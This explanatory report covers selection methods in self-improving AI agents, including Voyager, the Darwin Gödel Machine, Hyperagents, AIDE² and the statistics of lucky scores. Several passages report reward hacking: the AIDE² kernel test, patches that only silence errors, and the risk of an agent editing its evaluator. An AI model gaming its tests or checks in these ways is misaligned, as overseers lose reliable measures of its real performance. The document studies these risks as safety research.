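# How self-improving AI systems select among the tools and behaviours they generate

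## What is selected, and where the method came from

A self-improving AI agent is a program that rewrites parts of itself, measures whether the changes helped, and builds on those that did. Its core is a language model, which on its own only produces text. To get the model to repair software or play a game, engineers surround it with ordinary code: standing instructions, tools it can call (open a file, run a command), notes from earlier work, a control loop that feeds each result back to the model, and checks on the output. Engineers call this code the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. A harness is mostly program code and plain English, and current models write both well, so a model can edit the harness it runs in. In this report, a "component" is any part that the system generated and can keep or drop, such as a tool, a skill, a prompt, a memory rule or a piece of agent code.

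Writing components is cheap. Some help, some do nothing and some do damage, so the system needs a rule for which ones stay. Most such systems use some form of the same loop:

1. Generate a variant, by having the model propose a change to an existing version.
2. Run the variant on a set of tasks.
3. Score the results. The score is the variant's fitness.
4. Keep the variant or drop it.
5. Choose which of the surviving versions to vary next, and go back to the start.

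### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical coding agent has three tools, which let it open a file, edit a file and run a command. It is tested on 60 bug reports, each with a code repository and hidden checks that pass only when the bug is fixed. The starting version fixes 18. Its logs show that when it fails, it tends to use up its allowed steps opening files one after another to find where a function is defined.

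The system gives these logs and the harness code to the model and asks for one improvement. The model writes a text-search tool, about twenty lines long, that takes a phrase and a folder and returns the file name and line number of every match. It also adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to search before opening files. The system starts this variant in an isolated environment and first checks whether it runs, because an agent can break its own file editor. It then tests the variant on the 60 bugs. The variant fixes 23, so the system keeps it.

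Next the model proposes that the tool return ten lines of surrounding code with each match. In a large repository this fills the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once, and the score falls to 21. A system that keeps only its best version deletes this one and returns to the version that scored 23, but a system with an archive, a store of earlier versions including some that are not the best, can come back to it later. If it does, and the model then limits the output to the five most relevant matches, the agent fixes 27.

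The score of 23 in this example measures the whole agent. The agent gained the search tool and the new sentence of instructions at the same time, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether a few of the five extra fixes were luck.

### Agents, programs and skills

The example selects among whole agents. Each version gets one score, and its components are kept or discarded together, so a useless tool can persist because the same version contains a good one.

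Other systems select among programs that solve one problem, such as a function that packs boxes into as few bins as possible. The function is the end product, and the agent that writes it stays the same, except that good earlier functions go into the prompt for later attempts. Calling this self-improvement is a stretch, but the loop is the same and much of the technique carries over.

A system can also select among individual tools or skills in a library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. Li identifies six structurally different things that go by that name, including code functions, written lessons and small add-ons to a model's weights. Li treats the library as part of the agent's state, and the check a skill must pass to enter it as the selection mechanism. Any skill that passes changes how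 the agent acts from then on.

Checking one skill takes far less work than running a whole benchmark, but it tests less. A test of the search tool might check whether it finds a known phrase in a known folder. The version that returned ten extra lines per match would pass that test, even though the agent fixed two fewer bugs with it.

In all of these cases the language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, usually stay as they were. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a notation that makes the point exactly. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), where Γ is the control flow, ψ the underlying model, C the context (prompts and memory) and W the set of tools; a system with several interacting parts has one ψ, C and W for each. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that produces the next system from the present one:

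Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did on a task and r is the feedback it received. The designer looks for the f that maximizes total performance over a sequence of tasks. When only the harness evolves, ψ is the same on both sides of the equation, while Γ, C and W may differ. Selection is part of f and has no term of its own. The notation also derives each system from its immediate predecessor, so a loop with an archive needs an extra term for the stored versions.

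Some systems do retrain the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into changes to the model's weights and changes to the harness. It describes weight changes as slower but more stable, and harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. A team that rents a model through a company's interface often cannot change its weights. Harness changes are also easier to audit, because each one is a difference between two text files that a person can read and undo.

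### What "open-ended" means

Researchers often describe these searches as open-ended. The word comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, and it refers to something biological evolution appears to do, which is to go on producing new kinds of things without settling down. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that a workshop on the subject found no single test for it. Their own provisional list has four entries, each of which must keep happening:

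- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions;
- the evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in the capacity for further adaptation;
- major transitions, in which separate reproducing things become parts of a larger one;
- semantic evolution, in which the meanings of elements in the system shift.

They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective. This matters because one of the models they discuss generates new entities without end, but the entities are all statistically much alike. An agent that kept renaming its own tools forever would be open-ended in the same empty sense.

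In work on self-improving agents, "open-ended" usually means something weaker than the older idea. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of one such coding agent, applies the term to a search that adds new agents to a growing archive and may branch off from any of them. A loop that scores every version on the same 60 bugs cannot score above 60, however many variants it produces. But the distinction that Packard and colleagues take from Rasmussen and Sibani, between optimization and expansion, still applies. Expansion enlarges the space of possibilities. For example, an agent that acquires a search tool has a new action available, and later versions can build on it.

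The example shows why it can help to keep versions that are not the best. The improvement from 23 to 27 took two changes, and the first alone made things worse, so a search that accepts only improvements would never make the second. Scores are also noisy, so a version that scored 21 may be no worse than one that scored 23. The drawback is that running mediocre parents leaves fewer runs for the best one, and most mediocre parents never lead to an improvement.

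### Evolving programs

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, kept programs that could copy themselves and gave them no score. It filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Programs persisted by copying themselves before a routine called the reaper deleted them. When memory filled up, the reaper deleted the oldest programs first, but it reached programs that made errors sooner. Short parasites that used their neighbours' copying code appeared without anyone designing them. Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, added a reward. Programs that computed certain logical functions received extra processor time and so copied themselves faster. Each new program overwrote an existing one, so Avida kept programs that reproduced quickly, and its designers could influence which ones did by choosing the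 functions to reward.

Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in 2008, removes the objective. It scores a variant by how far its behaviour is from that of its nearest neighbours, among both current variants and an archive of past ones. Variants that repeat earlier behaviour are discarded, even if they perform well. Lehman and Stanley were thinking of mazes where the direct route towards the goal ends in a wall, so rewarding closeness to the goal traps the search.

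MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, reintroduced selection by score while preserving variety. The designer picks a few features, such as the coding agent's number of tools and average number of steps per bug, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each new variant falls into one cell. If the cell is empty, the variant stays. If it is occupied, the method keeps whichever of the two variants scores higher. An agent with two tools that fixes 19 bugs can then survive alongside one with nine tools that fixes 27, because they are in different cells.

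FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, replaced random mutation with a language model. People wrote an evaluator and the outline of a program, and the model rewrote one function inside it, using earlier high-scoring versions included in its prompt. FunSearch discarded programs that crashed or ran too long. It kept the valid ones in separate groups, called islands, and periodically cleared the weaker half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island. One of its results was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any previously known. FunSearch selected programs that each addressed one problem, and it did not edit itself.

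### Voyager's library

Systems that select skills usually descend from Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from earlier in 2023. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 only through queries, with no access to its weights. Voyager uses one prompt to get a next task that is new but not too hard, which Wang and colleagues compare to novelty search, and another to get code that performs the task. It runs the code in the game and returns error messages and game feedback to the model. GPT-4, prompted separately as a critic, then judges whether the task is complete, based on the task and the agent's state, including its inventory. If it is complete, Voyager adds the code to its skill library with a description of what the code does. If four rounds fail, Voyager moves on and may retry the task later. For each new task, it retrieves the five stored skills whose descriptions fit best.

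The library helped Voyager most in a new world with unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three runs, after an average of 36 rounds. In the original world, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds with the library and 29 without, but stone tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without, and three runs per condition are too few to establish small differences.

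Voyager rejected some code before adding it to the skill library, but Wang and colleagues describe no step that removes a skill afterwards. Their published pseudocode has calls to retrieve and add skills, but none to delete them. One of the printed examples carries the suffix "V2", which suggests that a later version of a skill could join or replace an earlier one, but they do not explain what happened to the first. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), which ran Voyager again with a newer model, calls the library append-only and reports that three training runs ended with 615, 909 and 1,707 skills. Later systems added ways to retire stored skills.

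Voyager's check for admitting new skills was also less rigorous than reviews suggest, because GPT-4 judged whether the code, once run in the game, had achieved the task. Li's survey lists the check as a unit test, and *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, credits Voyager's success to deterministic verification by execution.

### From proof to measurement

Other researchers studied when a program should be allowed to rewrite itself. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored the rules of thumb that guided it as data that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Their point follows an earlier criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their survey. In the 1990s Schmidhuber worked on a method that judged self-modifications by long-run reward and undid those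 that had not improved it.

His Gödel machine of 2003 set a far stricter standard. The machine holds a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and its goal. It searches for a proof that switching to new code now would yield more expected utility than continuing to search, and it rewrites itself only when it finds one. It therefore passes over even very useful changes if it cannot prove that they are useful.

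For the coding agent, the proof would have to show that a text-search tool raises the expected number of bugs fixed. That would require a formal account of how a language model with billions of weights will react to the new tool, and of which bugs will be reported, and nobody has either. Sakana AI calls the requirement impractical, and its Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with scores on coding benchmarks.

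Replacing proof with testing makes the method usable, but its reliability then depends entirely on the test. A valid proof covers every case that its axioms describe, whereas a score of 23 covers only 60 bugs, on the day of the run, as judged by whatever checks somebody wrote. If those checks accept patches that only silence error messages, the loop will favour agents that write such patches. *SoK* cites a benchmark on which agents with self-generated skills scored on average 1.3 percentage points below agents with none, and attributes the result to skills that entered use without repeated verification. Voyager's record also suggests that selection depends on the quality of the checks, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Its critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. An error of that kind rejects a good skill, which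 the agent can attempt again, but the opposite error would admit a faulty skill to a library that had no described way of removing it.

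## Setting the test: what is scored and what the system may rewrite

Before a self-improving loop starts, whoever runs it has to choose which files the system may edit and which score is used to decide what it keeps. Both choices limit what the search can find. For example, a system that cannot edit the prompt it uses to propose changes will propose them in much the same way on round 100 as on round 1.

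### How much the system may edit

The narrowest choice is to let the system rewrite only a folder of tools. The coding agent in the earlier example could then write its text-search tool but could not add the instruction to search before opening files, so it might never call the tool. The advantage is that an auditor has only a few small files to read.

A wider choice is to let the system rewrite its whole harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, except for one step that its designers wrote and the system cannot change. In that step, a language model follows a fixed prompt to propose one improvement, based on the agent's code and the log of a task. The agent then makes the change to its own code. The system can still get better at improving itself, because the coding agent that makes the edits is also the one scored on the benchmark. But *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)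 points out that this depends on the task being coding. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to write better poetry has not learned to edit its own code. *Hyperagents* therefore lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes as well.

The scope can also extend below the harness. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for such experiments, lets an agent change training data, training settings and harness together. This requires more checks, so the agent must produce all its training examples during the run, and an audit afterwards looks for 13-word overlaps between those examples and the test tasks. The scores come from single runs on tasks that the agent had seen during development, so they are not enough to establish whether the wider scope improves results.

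### Rewriting the improver

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the test scores, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues started with minimal versions of both. The initial task agent passes the task to a language model in a single call and returns the reply. The initial meta agent has a command line and a file editor. It receives the location of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds left, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

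In each round, the meta agent of an archived version writes a changed copy of the whole program, and the copy joins the archive if it runs. The most important comparison here is with a system in which the original meta agent makes every edit, even when later versions contain a changed one. If the system with the editable meta agent does better, the changes to the meta agent must have helped.

Zhang and colleagues ran two tasks together. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes the function that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The training task was walking forward, and the final test was raising the torso as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives median scores, with 95% confidence intervals, on test tasks not used for selection.

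| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagent, improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, fixed prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

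The hyperagent beat its frozen counterpart by a statistically significant margin on both tasks, but the paper-review figures exaggerate the gap. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the underlying model could presumably already judge papers to some degree. Part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format, and the frozen improver's median of 0.0 may mean little more than that most of its runs never fixed it.

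The last row of the table gives a stronger baseline, in which a person rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt for the new tasks. This closed most of the gap with the hyperagent's scores, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant on either task. In coding, which the original prompt was designed for, the hyperagent went from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark and the original machine from 0.142 to 0.307. The editable improver therefore seems to have saved people the work of adapting the prompt to each new field, but it is unclear whether it scores higher than a well-adapted prompt.

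A transfer experiment gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it generate 50 new versions of the task agent, and measured how much the best version improved on the first. By filtering the stored code changes file by file, they could transfer either half of the program without the other. With both halves transferred, the median improvement was 0.630. The meta agent alone gave 0.620, and none of its five runs fell below 0.55. The task agent alone gave 0.100, with runs ranging from 0.00 to 0.56, and starting from scratch gave 0.0. Something in the improvement procedure evidently carried over to the new field. The benefit seems to be faster early progress more than a higher final score, because over 200 rounds with an editable improver,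 transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones 0.610, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The meta agents wrote their own record-keeping tools: a tracker for scores across versions, a memory file for conclusions, and a monitor for lopsided answers. The monitor flagged one version that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. The memory file is less reliable than it looks. One entry ranks a version with 63% accuracy above one with 61%, but if those scores come from the usual 100 papers, each has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of nearly five points.

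Another reservation is the amount of computation required. A run of 100 rounds used about 33 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for the edits and another 51 million for testing. The computation per round can also vary, since an evolved agent may call the model more often than its ancestors did. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind claims of this kind, gives *Hyperagents* full marks for separating test tasks from training and for testing the improver itself, but only partial marks for comparing methods at equal budgets. A toy experiment by Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, suggests why such comparisons matter. Lu's program learned a hidden yes-or-no rule by choosing questions to put to a teacher. After the kind of input changed, a version that could revise how it chose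 questions had on average settled the answers for 50% of inputs while still learning, compared with 9% for a version that could not. A simple greedy rule did better than both and used fewer resources than the self-revising version.

Even in *Hyperagents*, the system could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. Except in one side experiment, it also could not change how parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent gaming of the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. The evaluator is the most important part to fix, because an agent that could edit it could raise its score without getting better at the tasks.

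### A public score and a private grade

An agent can fit its work too closely to a score it can see, even when the evaluator is locked. To reduce this risk, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², which uses one score to guide the agent and another to select it (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). The agents do research engineering, which here means editing code to raise a given measure of its quality.

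AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, for instance training a model to make accurate predictions. It tries one solution after another and sees a public score for each. When its budget runs out, it hands in one solution of its choice, and the system scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is the average over all T tasks:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

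Here r₁ is the private score of the solution agent a submitted for task 1, and so on. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the results. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and rewrites the incumbent, the best version so far. The rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher.

Suppose the incumbent averages 0.78 on the public scores of three tasks and 0.72 on the private ones. A rewrite gets public scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, which average 0.80, and private scores of 0.82, 0.66 and 0.62, which average 0.70. The rewrite beats the incumbent on the public average, but AIDE² grades it on the private average and rejects it. Across three actual runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

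The private data are hidden only from the inner agent. Scores on them determine which versions survive, so for the loop as a whole they belong to the search set, the tasks used for selection. Checking what the loop really gained requires a held-out set that plays no part in selection. It also matters what the proposer can read. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed prompt that asks for improvements includes the benchmark's hidden tests, along with a request to propose nothing specific to one repository. The model that plans the agent's next version can therefore see tests that are hidden from the agent while it works.

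The other main design choice is to give every version the same number of dollars per task, which covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions. A version therefore can't win just by spending more to try more solutions, and the loop favours versions that spend less on each attempt. The starting agent pasted its full history into every prompt for a new or improved solution, so its prompts kept growing. The final version used a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. The loop also tried combining answers from several model calls but never kept the idea, because those calls used money that could have paid for more search.

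The budget doesn't cover the outer loop. AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose rewrites and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash to run every candidate, since testing a candidate cost far more than proposing it. *RSIGym* similarly bills the research agent's own model calls separately from the run's budget. A fixed budget makes versions comparable with each other, but it doesn't show whether the whole search was worth the cost.

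### What eight days of search produced

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had worked on for two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

Since the loop had selected on that grade, Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. Three resemble the kinds of task in the search set but share no tasks with it: ALE-Bench (optimization problems from programming contests), MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) and FML-Bench (tasks in machine-learning research code). The fourth, WeatherBench 2, has the agent improve the core of a weather-forecasting model, which is unlike the kinds of task in the search set. Higher scores are better on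 all four, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, as a fraction) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (% improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
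| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The evolved versions beat the starting agent on every test, which is good evidence that the run produced real improvements. The results against the human-built agent are mixed. Version 85 is clearly ahead on ALE-Bench and level on FML-Bench. On MLE-Bench its lead is about the size of the error, and the weather result comes from only one task with three runs per agent. The last two accepted changes, which separate version 47 from version 85, brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench.

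The improvements also held after a change of model. On ALE-Bench, at a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in the version 85 harness scored 1858, while the much more expensive Fable 5 in the starting harness scored 1796. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the new harness made no measurable difference with Fable 5.

The human-built agent, not the evolved agents, wrote the rewrites throughout the main run, which left a question about whether to call the process "recursive". Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, with six new runs of 50 steps starting from version 47. Version 47 proposed the changes in three runs, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs using version 47 got near their final level after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but with only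 three runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The experiments show that a loop can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is any better at running the loop.

### Less reward hacking, for unknown reasons

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A loop that selects agents by their score might produce agents that are good at reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on a kind of task that was absent from the search set: writing fast kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip.

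Each agent tried to speed up a kernel and saw only how fast it ran alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured how much of the gain remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but lost over half of that gain in the training program or crashed there. The grade did not measure this behaviour. On 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the starting agent reward-hacked in 55% of cases, version 47 in 39%, version 85 in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%.

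With 38 cases, those percentages mean a fall from 21 cases to 12, and version 85 differs from the human-built agent by three cases. If the cases were independent, the fall would be about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. They are probably not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear with more than one network. All the evolved versions also come from a single lineage, so nobody knows whether another run would show the same trend.

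The cause is also unknown. Selection on private scores may have favoured agents whose solutions generalise beyond the test they can see. But version 85 also adds a line to every code-writing prompt with a reminder of the private data and a request for robust solutions, and that line alone might account for much of the change. Two other additions, a patch to a broken scoring script and a rule against lucky scores that never changed a choice, seem less likely causes. Srikanth and colleagues do not report rerunning the loop with selection on the public score or repeating the kernel test without the added line, one of which would be needed to separate these explanations.

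### How much of a winning score is luck

If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 60 tasks, it will pass 30 on average. The standard error of its pass rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points, so scores of 26 or 34 are ordinary. If a loop produces 99 such agents, all equally good, some will score well above 50% by chance. The highest of 99 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which here is 2.5 × 6.5 ≈ 16 points. The winner will therefore pass about 40 of the 60 tasks, or 66%, but its average pass rate on new tasks will still be 50%.

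Sixteen points is close to the worst case, because it rests on the assumption that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. If part of the luck comes from which 60 tasks ended up in the set, all 99 agents share that part, so it can't create differences between their scores.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the more realistic case in which candidates do differ. Let s be the spread of their true quality and e the spread of their individual luck. The measured scores then have a spread of σ = √(s² + e²), and the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real is h² = s²/σ². On a fresh set of tasks, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its improvement by

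(1 − h²) × σ × κ

on average, where κ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Take four candidates with s = 3 points and e = 6.5. Then σ is about 7.2 and h² about 0.18. The winner appears 7.4 points better than the average candidate and is really 1.3 points better. With 99 equal candidates s is zero, so h² is zero as well and the whole lead is luck.

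The rule "keep it if it scores higher" adds to the problem because it favours changes that got lucky measurements. If a change makes the agent 6.5 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 6.5 points, the change will still pass about one time in six. When it passes, it will look 3.4 points better on average.

Hu and Tang let small language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and scored the results on both the search set used to choose among them and 600 held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later ones improved on the current version, depending on the setting. After up to 20 rounds with a search set of 16 items, the final search score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the task was sorting bank customers' questions, the measured gain with 16 items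 was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hu and Tang found the same bias in GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of candidates. When GEPA started from an already good program and used 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

AIDE² is exposed to the same effect, and Srikanth and colleagues note that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of a run. The number of acceptances alone is weak evidence of real improvement. If 100 equally good agents received grades that differed only by luck, they would still set about four new records after the first grade (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2), and the three runs averaged 4.3. The timing of acceptances in the main run does suggest real improvement. Lucky records soon become rare, so luck alone should produce one or two after step 25, but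 the run had five. The outside benchmarks are even stronger evidence, since luck on the search set cannot help an agent there.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test more. If the luck comes from the agent's own randomness, running each of the 60 tasks four times halves the standard error and shrinks the illusory 16-point gain to 8. For 99 candidates, that means about 23,800 task runs instead of 5,900. If the set of tasks is unrepresentative, only adding more tasks will help.

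*Hyperagents* saves money by testing each new version on a small sample first. On mathematics grading, a version had to get at least one of ten tasks right to go on to the full training set. An agent with a true accuracy of 20% would fail that check about one time in nine, so the check loses some candidates that can do part of the work.

A larger search set can also reduce the number of candidates a system can test. In Hu and Tang's loops, moving from 16 to 256 items raised the true gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but brought no clear benefit on school mathematics. In GEPA, which runs a fixed number of evaluations, the larger set didn't raise true gains, because the small set left room for about ten times as many candidates.

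Re-testing the winner on fresh tasks takes far fewer evaluations, because only the first and last versions are tested. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items that had not been used in selection. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had already used on candidates. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting a difference of a few points would take a few hundred items. The tasks also stop being fresh once anyone uses the result to choose another version. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the held-out result along with the whole course of a run under a fixed budget, including how many previously solved tasks a new version fails, because a single peak score shows none of this.

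Some systems use a statistical gate to stop bad changes from entering along the way, which a re-test at the end cannot do. *PACE* (2026) compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks, one after another, and counts only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. Hu and Tang compare the test to a gambler who starts with one unit and bets half of what he has on the candidate each time. The candidate is accepted if the total reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of error. At α = 5%, that is 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row from the start. The test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, so confirming an obvious improvement takes few tasks. But the limit on errors applies to each candidate separately. If none of 99 candidates were an improvement, PACE could still be expected to let in up to five at α = 5%.

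Hu and Tang add that a guarantee of this kind holds for a candidate fixed in advance and tested on new tasks. It no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or uses the same tasks every round. They tried several gates in complete runs, and none beat the plain rule of accepting whatever scores higher. Choosing a candidate on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average, and a gate calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points lower, though both differences could be chance. A conventional significance test did worse, ending 7.4 points lower on question classification with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger, presumably because so strict a test rejects real improvements along with false ones. When the search set is reused, the plain rule may also keep out some bad changes, and perhaps some good ones, because once a lucky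 version becomes the incumbent, its inflated score is hard to beat.

These experiments covered short instructions and models of at most 27 billion parameters, with no agents or code, so a gate may still be worthwhile in a loop that rewrites a whole harness. A harmful edit to a file editor can do more damage than a badly worded instruction. The acceptance loop in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) is designed for cases where the agent also writes its own tests. The agent may use those tests for debugging, but deployment depends on a fixed audit that compares the candidate with the incumbent on hidden cases. The agent never sees the cases or the scores. A separate set of cases is used to measure the result after deployment. An operator who copies this design needs three sets of tasks, and the audit set will gradually become less reliable too,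 because every decision to accept or reject a version depends on it.

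## Keeping an archive and choosing which version to build on

AIDE² builds only on its incumbent, so a rewrite that fails to beat the incumbent is never built on. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead stores every version that still functions, however well it performs, and almost any of them can later become the parent of a new version. Many later systems keep this design but change the rule for choosing the parent.

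### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a single, deliberately simple coding agent. (The paper came out in May 2025 and went to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.) The agent had two tools. One ran commands, and the other was a file editor that could show or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. From this agent the system made 80 new ones by repeating five steps:

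1. Draw a parent from the archive.
2. Show OpenAI's o1 model the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and have o1 describe one improvement in the form of a bug report.
3. Give the parent this report and let it edit a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on ten tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, test it on another 140.
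5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The figures in step 4 are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The last step has no minimum score, so only the first step selects for higher scores. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children qualified for the archive, which also kept the starting agent.

### How it draws a parent

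An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The first factor is an S-shaped curve that rises with the score. It has a slope setting of 10 and reaches one half at a score of 0.5, the values that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments. The second factor shrinks as the agent accumulates children. An agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

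Take an archive of three agents:

| Score | Working children | Score factor | Child factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent had a 61% chance of being selected before it had any children. Its first working child halved its weight to 0.25, below the untried agent's 0.40. The rule quickly reduces a leading agent's chance of being selected, but never to zero.

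Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's chance of being selected as roughly proportional to its score, but the chance rises faster than that. A score of 0.40 gets 5.7 times the weight of a score of 0.20. This makes selection sensitive to luck. An agent that truly solves 40% of tasks has a standard error of 6.3 points on a 60-task test. Its score factor is 0.16 if it scores one standard error too low and 0.41 if it scores one standard error too high. The formula also treats a score from 60 tasks the same as one from 200. The child factor limits the effect of luck, because a lucky agent loses its advantage once it has had a few children.

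The count includes only children that can still edit code. An agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, so the search can keep selecting it and producing more broken children. Counting every attempt would be an easy change, but it would penalize a good parent for a few unlucky edits.

### What the search found

After 80 children, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent from a separate run scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, with o3-mini doing the tasks.

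Those Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks used to guide the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier, yet the winning agent scored seven points lower on the full benchmark. Such a drop is expected when the winner is chosen on a noisy score, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

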